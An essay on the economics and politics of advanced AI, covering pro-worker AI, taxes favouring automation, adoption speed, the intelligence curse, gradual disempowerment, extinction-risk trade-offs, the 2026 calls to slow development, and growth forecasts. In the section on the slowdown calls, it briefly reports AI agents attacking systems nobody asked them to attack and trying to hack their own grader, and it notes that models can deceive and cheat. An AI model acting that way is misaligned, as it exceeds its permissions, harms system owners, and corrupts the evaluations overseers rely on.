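Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, imagine three AI tools for American aircraft mechanics, whose median pay is $79,000. The first would let "any kid with a screwdriver" maintain a plane. Airlines would no longer pay extra for training that the job didn't require, so mechanics' pay would fall even if airlines hired more of them. The second would help trained mechanics diagnose rare faults, which would make their skills more useful but also let beginners do work that only veterans could do before. The third would teach mechanics to maintain spacecraft, a growing field with few experienced workers to compete against.

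Each case depends on whether the skill stays scarce. Air traffic controllers earn about $145,000 a year and school crossing guards about $40,000, largely because almost anyone can learn to be a crossing guard in a few days. If an AI tool let almost anyone direct aircraft, flying might get cheaper, but controllers would lose most of their pay advantage.

Acemoglu and colleagues therefore consider a technology clearly good for workers only if it creates new tasks that need new expertise, as fiber-optic cable did for electricians. They see such tasks as the main reason automation has not driven labor's share of income to zero, and cite an estimate that more than six in ten American workers in 2018 had specialties that did not exist in 1940. But after 1980, much of the new work went to professionals, technicians and managers, while machines mostly displaced factory and office workers.

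Firms may not choose tools that make workers more valuable, even if those tools also make firms more productive. One reason is that automation can raise profits while lowering total income. Suppose a technician earns $60 an hour at a very profitable firm but could earn only $40 elsewhere. A machine that does the work for $50 an hour saves the firm $10, but it uses $50 of resources to free up labor worth $40. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that firms target automation at tasks where workers earn more than they could elsewhere. Developers build what these firms want, and many also regard AGI as the highest goal of their field.

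The economist Joshua Gans, in *WTF is pro-worker AI?*, complains that Acemoglu and colleagues' paper left him unsure what pro-worker AI is. Some of the paper's examples support him. Empowerment Companion, an AI assistant for cleaners, explains how to remove a stain and checks the finished work. Amazon's Flex app monitors delivery drivers and can dismiss them. Acemoglu and colleagues guess that the two differ more in intention than in technology, and they cannot tell whether employers will come to use Empowerment Companion the way Amazon uses Flex. A government would therefore have trouble writing a rule that subsidizes one and discourages the other.

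### How taxes favor machines

The tax system is a more definite target. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, estimate that the effective tax rate on American labor is 25.5 to 33.5 percent. The rate on equipment and software fell from about 20 percent in 2000 to 10 percent in the 2010s, then to 5 percent after the 2017 tax reform. About half of the decline came from rules that let firms deduct the cost of a machine sooner.

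Imagine a cashier who will do a day's work for $70 after tax. With a 30 percent tax on labor, the shop has to pay $100. A checkout machine costs $60 a day to run and maintain, including wear, and its investors want another $30 after tax. With a 5 percent tax on their return, the machine costs the shop about $92, so the shop replaces the cashier. Without any taxes, the cashier would cost $70 and the machine $90. With a 30 percent tax on both labor and the investors' return, the machine would cost about $103 and the cashier would keep the job.

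In the model of Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, the best tax rates would be about 18 percent on labor and 27 percent on capital. Replacing the tax rates of the 2010s with these would raise employment by 4 percent and the labor share by 0.8 percentage points. The overall benefit would be smaller, equivalent to 0.38 percent more consumption, partly because people would give up free time to work.

These results depend on how strongly the supply of capital responds to taxes. The model uses an elasticity of 0.65, meaning that a 1 percent rise in what investors keep after tax increases the supply of capital by 0.65 percent. In a comment published with the paper, the economist Eric Zwick cited estimates between 6 and 14. Robert Hall, another discussant, suggested that with an infinite elasticity the best tax on capital would be around 10 percent, roughly the actual rate. Acemoglu replied that the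 best studies find about 0.7, but he accepted that the evidence is noisy.

Studies of actual tax breaks for equipment give the argument limited support. Zwick reports that firms that bought more equipment because of the breaks paid more in total wages, and that local employment stayed the same or rose. In one study, such firms employed more skilled workers and fewer unskilled ones. Those breaks covered all sorts of equipment, though, so the studies provide little evidence about software that can do a whole job.

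The tilt has probably grown since. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025), that year's tax law cut the effective tax rate on new corporate equipment from 10.8 to 3.3 percent and the rate on prepackaged software from 20.2 to 1.8 percent. The Service's method differs from the 2020 paper's, so these rates can't be compared directly with the paper's rate on labor. The Service also expects the law to raise investment by only about 1.4 percent, which suggests that taxes only modestly influence what firms buy. The rate on corporate research is now minus 47 percent, a large subsidy that applies whether the research helps workers or replaces them.

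The Tax Foundation's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers* objects that the case against self-checkout machines leaves out the other useful work cashiers could do. This objection is good only if cashiers find comparable work quickly rather than spending a year unemployed.

A special tax on automation would be hard to run. Lawrence Katz, who also commented on the 2020 paper, doubted that tax officials could tell which machines replace people, and he expected firms to relabel their purchases. He preferred wage subsidies for workers at risk. A lower tax on labor wouldn't require anyone to classify software, but the government would need to replace the lost revenue.

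### What else governments could do

Tax reform is one of nine policies that Acemoglu and colleagues propose. The table combines two of the others, research grants and prize contests.

| Policy | Intended effect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Public spending on health care and education | Hospitals and schools buy AI that lets nurses and teachers do more | Federal incentives took electronic records from about 10 percent of hospitals to nearly all in under a decade |
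| Research grants and prize contests | Developers learn to build AI that works well with people | Some human-AI teams outperform both people and AI alone; others do worse |
| Equal taxes on labor and machines | Firms stop automating just to save tax | Modelled employment gains of 1 to 4 percent |
| Looser occupational licensing | Nurses with AI tools take on some of doctors' tasks | Most studies find that licensing raises prices, with mixed effects on quality |
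| Stricter competition policy | Start-ups can sell tools that do not suit the dominant AI firms | No direct test |
| Worker voice | Unions help set limits on surveillance and untested AI | No direct test |
| Legal rights over expertise | Workers gain control over AI trained on their work | No direct test |
| AI experts in government | Agencies know what to ask for when they buy AI | No direct test |

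The hospital example shows that public money can spread a technology, but it did not test whether public money can favor technology that raises wages. Evidence from individual AI tools is also thin. Schneider Electric's assistant for electricians and engineers reportedly halves the time engineers spend on maintenance reports, but Acemoglu and colleagues have no data on its effect on pay. Their best example comes from a Chinese delivery platform, which gave couriers with hearing impairments a chatbot that could speak to customers for them. The gap in customer reviews between these couriers and others disappeared.

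Health care is nevertheless a sensible place to start. American government insurance programs pay for about 43 percent of the country's $4.9 trillion in health spending. Federal AI research funding, by comparison, was close to $3 billion a year between 2022 and 2024. A health program that paid more for care by nurses with good AI tools could create a large market for those tools without the government telling developers how to build them.

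### Whether steering works once AI can do most jobs

Suppose an AI system diagnoses 80 of every 100 patients correctly, and a nurse using it gets 92 right. The nurse adds 12 correct diagnoses, and a better-designed tool might raise that number. But if the AI improves until it gets 97 right by itself, and the nurse sometimes overrules it wrongly, the clinic would do better without the nurse, however well the tool is designed. Creating new tasks for workers would not help either, because an AI that can learn any job can learn the new ones too.

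Acemoglu and colleagues reply that AGI is distant and that treating it as certain would be foolish. They also argue that current AI is better at assisting people than replacing them, because a tool that assists a doctor, such as a stethoscope, can be useful without the near-perfect reliability a robot surgeon would need.

The point about reliability gets weaker as AI makes fewer mistakes. Their argument for preparing for several futures is stronger. If AGI is 15 years away, a nurse who becomes more productive next year could benefit for most of that time, even if nobody predicted the date correctly. But steering would not give that nurse an income after AGI arrives.

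Steering general-purpose AI may also depend more on employers' incentives than on rules for developers, because employers decide how a model is used. A hospital, for example, can use the same model to advise its nurses or to replace them.

### Whether one country can steer alone

A country that discourages automation could lose business to countries that do not. If a car factory keeps workers in jobs that its foreign rivals have automated, it may lose its customers and then all its jobs. Katz cites French research in which automation raised employment, even among less-skilled workers, in industries that faced foreign competition but not in other industries.

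This is another reason to begin with hospitals and schools, which face much less foreign competition. Lower taxes on labor would also help exporters by making domestic workers cheaper to hire. Acemoglu and colleagues would add that tools that make workers more capable also make their firms more competitive. That argument holds where managers have overlooked a good tool or want to weaken their workers' bargaining position, but in an industry where full automation is cheaper, a country that steered alone would lose sales.

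### Why capable AI may spread slowly

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish inventing a method, such as a language model, from turning it into a useful product. People and firms must then decide to use the product, and its wider spread may require new laws or new ways of organizing work. Delays can arise at every step. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity, so by "normal" they do not mean minor.

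Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), gives examples. Almost a year after OpenAI added reasoning models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1 percent of users used them on any given day. A survey found that about 12 percent of doctors consulted a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before. Even widespread use may not make society richer. If AI lets both sides in a lawsuit file ten times as many documents, the case might cost just as much and end the same way.

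Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to help useful AI spread and to make society more resilient, so that it can better withstand harm and adapt to surprises. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* contrasts resilience with nonproliferation, which tries to keep dangerous AI out of most people's hands. Nonproliferation depends on a single barrier, while a hospital that fixes software flaws quickly is safer whichever model an attacker uses. To encourage adoption, the guide emphasizes reforming slow institutions such as air traffic control, which is stuck with mid-20th-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks.

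There is little direct evidence that these policies would work for AI. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor were only beginning to identify specific reforms. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced a research organization to study what slows AI's effects and how institutions should adapt. The subsidies for hospital records may be the most relevant precedent because they clearly sped up adoption, though the change still took years.

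### What the rapid progress of 2026 means for this view

Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI's effects to be slow even if capabilities grew quickly, so better models alone do not refute their claim. A rapid change in how people work and what the economy produces would count against it. In a reply to figures from Anthropic, Narayanan points out that AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, but that these companies still need engineers and release software only moderately faster, and that the benefits to users are unclear. Lambert (2026), in *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, likewise describes AI as marginal in everyday life, though he draws on a few weeks among friends and family.

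The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly or that progress has strict speed limits. One of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples gives this view some support. When OpenAI released GPT-5, which automatically selects when to use more reasoning, use of reasoning models rose dramatically without a slow change in habits, because users no longer had to choose. More capable AI might remove other obstacles in the same way, for example by learning a company's procedures without lengthy setup. A new firm that relied on AI agents from the start would have no old routines to change, although it would still need permits and customers.

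The largest uncertainty is recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI with little human help. According to the 2025 guide, researchers were nowhere close to it, and it would not overcome bottlenecks outside the AI itself, though the whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if someone achieves recursive self-improvement, as a footnote acknowledges. Anthropic has since estimated that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February.

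Narayanan replies that automating research tasks is different from speeding up progress. AI can take over any task that people can specify, but he expects people to remain essential for the hard-to-define work between tasks. In a July talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern. He also argued that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work, though jobs would change radically.

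In his reply to Anthropic, he goes further than the 2025 guide by treating the human bottleneck in AI research as worth protecting. He suggests that regulators focus on fully closed loops of self-improvement rather than on a model's compute use. Such regulation could be narrow, but it would restrict how companies develop AI as well as how people use it. Ordinary adoption policy would then depend on whether governments could control the pace of AI research.

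## The case that power and pace decide the outcome

Open markets, capital taxes and better tools for nurses all depend on a government that wants ordinary people to prosper and can act in time. Some writers on AGI doubt that governments will remain willing and able to do this. If a state no longer needs its citizens' work, its leaders may care less how citizens live. And if AI develops faster than institutions can respond, even well-meaning leaders may lose control of events. On this view, economic policy can secure prosperity only if citizens keep enough power to demand such policy and there is enough time to put it in place.

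### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse*, by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, begins with why powerful institutions look after people. Productive citizens pay taxes, and unhappy ones can vote a government out or rebel. If a government spends $150,000 educating a child who then pays $400,000 more in tax over a working life, the schooling pays for itself, even if the finance minister has no interest in children. If AI does the work instead, the schooling still costs $150,000 but brings in nothing, and a minister who wants revenue would rather build power stations for data centers. Companies have similar motives. Silicon Valley firms gave engineers high salaries and free meals because good engineers were scarce.

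Drago and Laine expect automation to move through organizations from the most junior jobs to the most senior. Once AI overtakes even exceptionally talented people, someone born poor can no longer get ahead through ability. Capital, natural resources and control over AI become far more valuable than human skill, and the states and companies that hold them lose their economic reason to invest in people. This can happen without any cruelty, because a government that spends heavily on supporting its population may fall behind a rival that spends the money on more AI.

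But elected governments also fund schools because parents vote, and they would still have that reason if they lost tax revenue from workers. For the curse to take full hold in a democracy, votes would have to lose their influence too.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, explain how that could happen without a sudden jump in AI's abilities or a rebellion by AI systems. They observe that economies, cultures and states mostly serve people today, though imperfectly. This is partly because people make deliberate choices, such as voting or boycotting a company, and partly because these systems need people to function. Shops stock what households want because households have money, mainly from work. A government that orders its soldiers to fire on a crowd has to worry that they will refuse.

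AI then takes over these roles because it is cheaper or better. A company whose managers check every decision loses business to one that lets AI decide. Countries face the same pressure in defense and administration. Expectations can speed up the process, since students have little reason to spend years learning a skill that AI may soon have, and employers have little reason to train them.

As people become less necessary, their deliberate choices also have less influence. Strikes no longer stop production, and consumers with little income cannot affect what is produced. Elections may continue, but politicians rely on AI to advise them and to draft laws that few citizens can understand. Police forces that run on AI can detect protests early and do not refuse orders.

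Kulveit and colleagues argue that even a healthy state may fail to restrain a harmful economy, because the economy also influences the state. A company that profits from replacing workers can use the money to lobby for weaker rules, which lets it earn more and lobby harder. In the milder outcome they describe, people live comfortably in a growing economy but have little say over it. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many people cannot meet basic needs.

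Sharing the gains through the state, by taxing AI and paying everyone an income, would protect people from economic harm but leave them dependent on a government that no longer needed them. Such a government could delay payments to a region that voted against it. Making AI systems obedient would not solve the problem, because each system could do exactly what its owner wanted while people as a whole lost influence. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing this loss of influence.

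Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios assume every reaction makes matters worse and nobody organizes to resist. New technologies have usually provoked opposition that changed how people used them, and he expects the mere anticipation of advanced AI to cause serious social conflict. He soon had some support. By September 2026, American data centers were unpopular and members of Congress were begging the House speaker to keep them in session so that they could act on AI, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Such resistance makes a slide into powerlessness less likely, but it works because politicians still need voters and companies still need workers and building permits. It is a reason to expect people to fight back while they have that leverage, but it is little evidence of what would happen if they lost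 it.

### What oil states show

The name "intelligence curse" comes from the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. Drago and Laine point to the Democratic Republic of Congo, which has more than $24 trillion in untapped minerals, but where an estimated 73.5 percent of people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. This is weak evidence for their theory, because untapped minerals earn the government no money and decades of conflict would probably have kept the country poor anyway.

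Oman and Equatorial Guinea make a better comparison. Both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and one autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. Oman expanded its public services quickly, and child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept most of the money, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who drew the comparison, argue that rulers with resource wealth tend to keep it for themselves unless they fear being overthrown. If so, when a state doesn't need workers for its income, how it treats its people depends on whether they can threaten their rulers. Drago and Laine doubt that people could threaten a state equipped with AI surveillance and autonomous drones.

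The evidence on democracy is more encouraging for rich countries. In a 2019 study, Masi and Ricciuti found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracies beforehand did not. Norway, which now saves its oil money in a national fund, is the best-known example. The Norwegian economist Steinar Holden notes that it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with an efficient civil service, working courts and an active press, and he is unsure how far other countries could copy Norway. Among the countries that lead in AI, the United States was a democracy long before AI, while China was not.

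But even Norway has always needed its people. Oil supplies about 30 percent of the state's revenue, and people still staff its hospitals, ministries and army. No oil state has been able to do without its population entirely, so the study cannot show whether good institutions would survive AGI. History suggests that the need for workers helped build those institutions. Kulveit and colleagues say that investment in public education contributed to the later transitions to democracy in South Korea and Taiwan.

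AI also differs from oil in one way that makes the outlook for citizens worse and in another that makes it better. Oil runs out, which gives a government such as Saudi Arabia's a reason to develop other industries and the people to work in them. AI would keep improving, so it would give governments less reason to do this. But many companies that use AI sell to households at home and would lose customers if most people had no income, whereas an oil exporter can sell to foreigners and hardly needs its own citizens to be able to afford petrol. The need for customers would restrain these companies at least until their owners could profit mainly by trading with one another.

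The oil comparison suggests that citizens would have reason to worry about their bargaining power if their government came to rely mostly on taxes from companies with few employees. In 2022 corporate taxes made up 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, whereas Saudi Arabia gets 75 percent of its revenue from oil. This warning sign might come too late, however, because a state could automate its police long before its tax base changed.

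### Whether rich countries would keep supporting people

Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, think the pessimists may be too fatalistic. Nearly every developed country already pays large sums to people whose work earns little or nothing, including the old, the disabled and the destitute. Rich taxpayers comply partly because a legal system funded by the others' taxes would punish any one of them who refused. In principle, this arrangement could last forever even if none of the recipients ever worked.

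However, the people who receive this support have close ties to people who do work. A pensioner may have paid taxes for 40 years and have children who would otherwise have to pay the pensioner's rent. Most workers expect to grow old, and any of them could become disabled. A government that abolished pensions would therefore anger the workforce it relies on. After AGI, pensioners' relatives could still vote, but they could no longer close the ports by striking. Today's welfare states are good evidence that voters will support people who cannot work, but much weaker evidence about what a government would do if it could ignore voters.

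Trammell and Ho also have reservations, because a shock or a new bargain among the wealthy could end the arrangement. They note that regular gifts from robot owners could also, in theory, continue indefinitely, yet nobody proposes that everyone rely on them. They therefore compare policies by how much control over capital each gives to ordinary people. With a basic income, citizens influence companies only through the governments they elect. If they own shares, they can also vote as shareholders, and their dividends continue when a company moves abroad.

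The most extreme version would give every citizen legal title to some machines and a device that could switch them off, so that people could shut down production as strikers do now. Trammell and Ho concede that this may sound cartoonish and would be very dangerous if governments did it badly. But it does show a weakness in ordinary share ownership, which protects people only while courts enforce it. A state strong enough to cancel a basic income could probably confiscate shares too, though it would have to break property law, which might alarm large investors as well as small ones.

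### How much risk faster growth is worth

One reason to want AI to develop more slowly is that spreading ownership and strengthening institutions take years. Another is the danger that AI kills everyone. But a delay would also postpone income gains and medical progress. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, offers a simple way to compare extra growth with the risk of extinction.

In his first model, each year of running advanced AI raises everyone's consumption by 10 percent but carries a fixed chance of ending humanity. Jones values a year of life in terms of what people consume. For an average American, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and a year's consumption is about $40,000, so the ratio is roughly 6. Running the AI for another year is worthwhile as long as

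annual risk × value of a year of life < growth in consumption.

With a risk of 1 percent, the expected loss is 1 percent of six years' consumption, or 6 percent of one year's. The gain is 10 percent, so people should run the AI. With a risk of 2 percent, the expected loss is 12 percent, and they should never start. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up", but the example shows that the decision can depend on a difference in risk that nobody knows how to measure.

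In the 1 percent case, people should still stop once they are so rich that a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. How soon that happens depends on how quickly the value of extra income falls:

| What each doubling of consumption adds to well-being | How long to run the AI | Consumption at the end | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same amount every time | 40 years | 55 times today's | 33 percent |
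| Half as much as the doubling before | 4.5 years | 1.57 times today's | 4 percent |

In the second row, the value of a year of life is 7*c* − 1, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's American average. That value is 6 today and reaches 10 when *c* is 11/7, or about 1.57. At 10 percent growth, consumption reaches that level in about four and a half years.

In that case, well-being also has a ceiling. If the average American's life today scores 6, even infinite consumption would raise the score only to 7. Ordinary growth of 2 percent a year would provide half of that benefit anyway, once Jones discounts the future. Unlimited wealth would therefore justify a one-time extinction risk of at most about 7 percent. If AI also halved the death rate, the limit would rise to about 30 percent, because longer lives do not lose value the way extra income does.

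The model implies that people should disagree about pace. By the same formula, someone who consumes half the American average would accept an annual risk of up to 4 percent, while someone who consumes twice the average would accept less than 0.8 percent. Yet the poor have little influence over the pace. Jones told SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, that the entrepreneurs who design AI may be more willing to gamble than the average person.

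Jones also assumes that everyone gets the same growth, which the intelligence curse calls into doubt. If most of the gains went to others, an average American household's consumption might rise by only 5 percent a year. At an annual risk of 1 percent, the household's expected loss of 6 percent would exceed its gain, and it should oppose running the AI at all. Sharing the gains widely would therefore make a faster pace easier to justify.

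Jones acknowledges that his model, like Bostrom's simplest one, leaves out safety research during a delay. If a delay cut the annual risk from 2 percent to 1 percent, the right decision in his model would change from never running the AI to running it for years. The strongest argument for slowing down relies on the possibility that research during a delay would reduce the risk.

### The calls for a slower pace in 2026

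The September calls for slower AI development began with *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published on September 12. He gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since roughly the summer because it increasingly helps build its own successors. The second is an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the program that graded their work. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

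He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behavior. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can learn from them, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. This is an informed judgment, but he has not measured the effect, and he sells the technology.

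Amodei proposes three steps, none of which would stop companies from training models. First, outside evaluators would work inside each leading company with employee-like access, and he immediately committed Anthropic to this. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. They would need government help to do so, because some forms of coordination raise legal problems. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

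Within hours, the heads of rival companies backed him. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed on the need to "pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work, according to Berkowitz. David Sacks, a former Trump official, was unconvinced and challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he said, the appeal was a bid for regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the companies they regulate. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns.

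Others thought the companies were doing too little. Days before the essay, the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal.

The White House chose a voluntary accord, which six AI companies signed with Trump at the end of September. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Audits could expose a careless company, but because the accord is voluntary, each company still has the same commercial reasons to hurry.

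In November, Amodei went further and outlined a law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposes compulsory risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a slower pace in general. He still considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic also disclosed that it had delayed a training run. The delay partly answers Sacks's challenge, although it does not slow Anthropic's competitors.

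These proposals mainly address the safety of AI systems. They would do less about the loss of power that Kulveit and colleagues describe, which could happen even if AI never disobeys. Amodei does say that a slower pace would give the public more time to decide how to use AI. Whether people ended up with more power would depend on what governments did with that time, for instance whether they spread ownership or automated the police.

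Berkowitz noted that nobody in China was having a similar change of heart, and Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies are ahead of Chinese ones. If that lead were six months, slowing down without China would gain at most six months, well short of the year or two he hopes for. The rest would require an agreement with China that each side could verify.

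## How much growth AGI would bring, and how soon

The losses from delaying AGI and the amount there would be to share both depend on how fast an economy with AGI would grow. Jones assumed 10 percent annual growth in the calculations about extinction risk. Technology has raised output per worker in the developed world by about 2 percent a year since the Industrial Revolution, and serious forecasts of growth with AI range from barely above that rate to 30 percent a year or more.

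### Machines that build machines

In their review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023; final version 2026), Trammell and Korinek distinguish two ways AI could speed up growth. It could automate production, so that machines make goods and more machines without workers, or it could automate research, so that machines invent better machines. They find that automating production would greatly accelerate growth under almost any standard assumptions. The effect of automating research alone depends on how research works, which is much less certain.

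Suppose a stock of robots makes goods worth 40 percent of its value each year. If the owners spend half of this on new robots and 5 percent of the robots wear out each year, the stock and its output both grow by 15 percent a year, even if nobody invents anything. Today, owners who kept adding machines at that rate would soon run short of people to use them. If better designs raised the robots' yearly output to 60 percent of their value, growth would rise to 25 percent, and further improvements would raise it more.

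Limited land and minerals would slow this process, though perhaps not by much. Less than 5 percent of income today goes to owners of natural resources. In one version of the model, which assumes that machines can partly make up for scarce resources, long-run growth is a fixed multiple of the rate at which technology improves. The multiple is about 1.5 as long as production needs workers. If machines do all the work and landowners receive 5 percent of income, the multiple is 20, so technology that improves by 1 percent a year produces growth of 20 percent a year. If machines cannot make up for scarce resources, those resources will eventually limit output, but that limit may be distant, since sunlight delivers energy to the Earth more than 5,000 times as fast as people use it.

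Growth would still take time to build up after someone developed an AGI. If the existing robots could do only 1 percent of the physical work, and their number grew by 15 percent a year, it would take 33 years to have enough robots to do all of it. At 50 percent a year, it would take 11. Human workers could speed up the early growth by building robots too.

### Machines that do research

New ideas get harder to find as technology advances. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate that research effort has to grow by 3 percent to raise productivity by 1 percent. If AI did the research, that extra 1 percent of output could fund 1 percent more research, which would raise productivity by another third of a percent, then a ninth, and so on, for a total gain of 1.5 percent. On this estimate, automating research alone would make long-run growth 50 percent faster but would not make it accelerate indefinitely.

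The opposite happens if a 1 percent increase in research raises productivity by more than 1 percent, because each round of improvement is then bigger than the last. This may be true of the technologies behind AI. Chip efficiency has improved about five times as fast as the industry's research workforce has grown, and the efficiency of AI software also seems to have grown faster than the number of people working on it.

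Even without an explosion, research could speed up for years. If AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers. That stock of chips has been doubling about every ten months.

However, adding researchers does not always produce results faster. A clinical trial that follows patients for two years takes two years, no matter how many virtual scientists work on it. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* examines the limits on how much research can happen at once. Researchers may also need information that only a growing economy generates, such as how customers use a new product. Profits could be another obstacle, because few companies would pay to develop an invention if every invention were obsolete within a week.

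Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* that advances in one field can make up for diminishing returns in another, and that higher output pays for more research. In their simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5 percent of other sectors leads within six years to a singularity, in which growth keeps accelerating until output in the equations becomes infinite. No real economy could reach that point, but growth could be extremely fast before it hit a limit. The six years begin only once software research is fully automated, and Anthropic's estimate of Claude's role in its research is well short of that.

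### How a few remaining tasks limit output

Until AI can do everything, the tasks that still need people may hold back the rest. If a share *s* of all tasks becomes free, and the workers who did them move to the other tasks, total output is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − *s*))^(1 / (1 − *σ*)),

where *σ* is the elasticity of substitution between tasks and is below one. The formula holds the total amount of labor fixed.

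In the earlier example, an economy spends half its money on contract review and half on nursing. If contract review becomes free and the reviewers all retrain as nurses, the amount of nursing doubles. With an elasticity close to zero, people want the two in fixed proportions, so output doubles too. With an elasticity of 0.5, the abundant contract review is also useful in itself, so output quadruples. At that same elasticity, output only doubles if none of the reviewers can become nurses.

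| Share of tasks that becomes free | Elasticity near 0, workers move | Elasticity 0.5, workers move | Elasticity 0.5, workers stay put |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 2 times | 4 times | 2 times |
| 90 percent | 10 times | 100 times | 10 times |
| 99 percent | 100 times | 10,000 times | 100 times |

Most of the gain comes from automating the last few tasks. Each row shows a one-time increase, so continued growth requires continued automation. With an elasticity of 0.5 and plenty of machines, automating 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year gives growth of about 2 percent. Firms would have to automate almost 9 percent each year for growth of 20 percent.

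Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimate the gains from automation when displaced workers don't move to other work. Software accounts for about 2 percent of American GDP, so with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, making it free and unlimited would raise GDP by only 2 percent. Making all cognitive work free and unlimited would raise GDP by less than a fifth, if cognitive work is a third of GDP, as they assume, and the elasticity is 0.3, as they prefer. But if the displaced workers could do all the remaining work as well as the people and machines that do it now, the gain would be almost 80 percent. The real figure would probably be somewhere in between, and would rise as people retrained.

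### Why some models explode and others do not

Jones and Tonetti also simulate how growth changes as automation spreads through both production and research. They first estimate how fast machines have improved compared with people, and then let that difference continue:

| Model | Main assumption | Resulting growth |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti, based on all American business | Machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people | 2.5 percent a year by 2075 |
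| Jones and Tonetti, based on the computer industry | The difference is 9.5 points throughout the economy | Almost 10 percent by 2040, then an explosion before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people |
| Davidson and colleagues | AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors | An explosion within six years |
| Trammell and Korinek, automated production | Machines can replace workers throughout production | Very rapid growth, with no date attached |

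The 3.6-point estimate is fragile. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks firms had automated each year, a step they call "heroic". If the true rate was half ChatGPT's figure, their minimum estimate of the difference falls to 0.1 points. Their slow case also assumes that AI will be a continuation of past automation, so it is not evidence on whether AI will break with the past.

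Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that a computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert. He thinks growth will accelerate only after AI has taken over the vast majority of such tasks. Bayesian Investor's blog post responding to his work, *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, mainly because its author expects automation to happen sooner than Jones does.

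Full AGI could also choose the matrix. Bottlenecks of this kind are therefore a good reason to expect modest growth on the way to AGI, but not to expect growth to stay modest long after it arrives. Growth would then depend more on how quickly companies could build robots, chips and power stations, and on whether people insisted on having humans do some jobs.

### What forecasters expect

Early estimates were low. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to total factor productivity (TFP) growth over the following decade, or at most about 1 percent in total. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his data choices and arrived at 0.7 points a year, or about 7 percent over the decade. Both estimates predate the recent large improvement in AI's abilities, and both cover mainly production, leaving out most of the possible effects of automating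 research.

The Forecasting Research Institute's working paper *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports on a survey, run from October 2025 to February 2026, of 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 people with a record of accurate forecasts and 401 members of the public. The median forecast in every group was American growth of 2.5 percent a year. Government agencies and private firms typically forecast 2 percent in the medium run and 1.7 percent in the long run.

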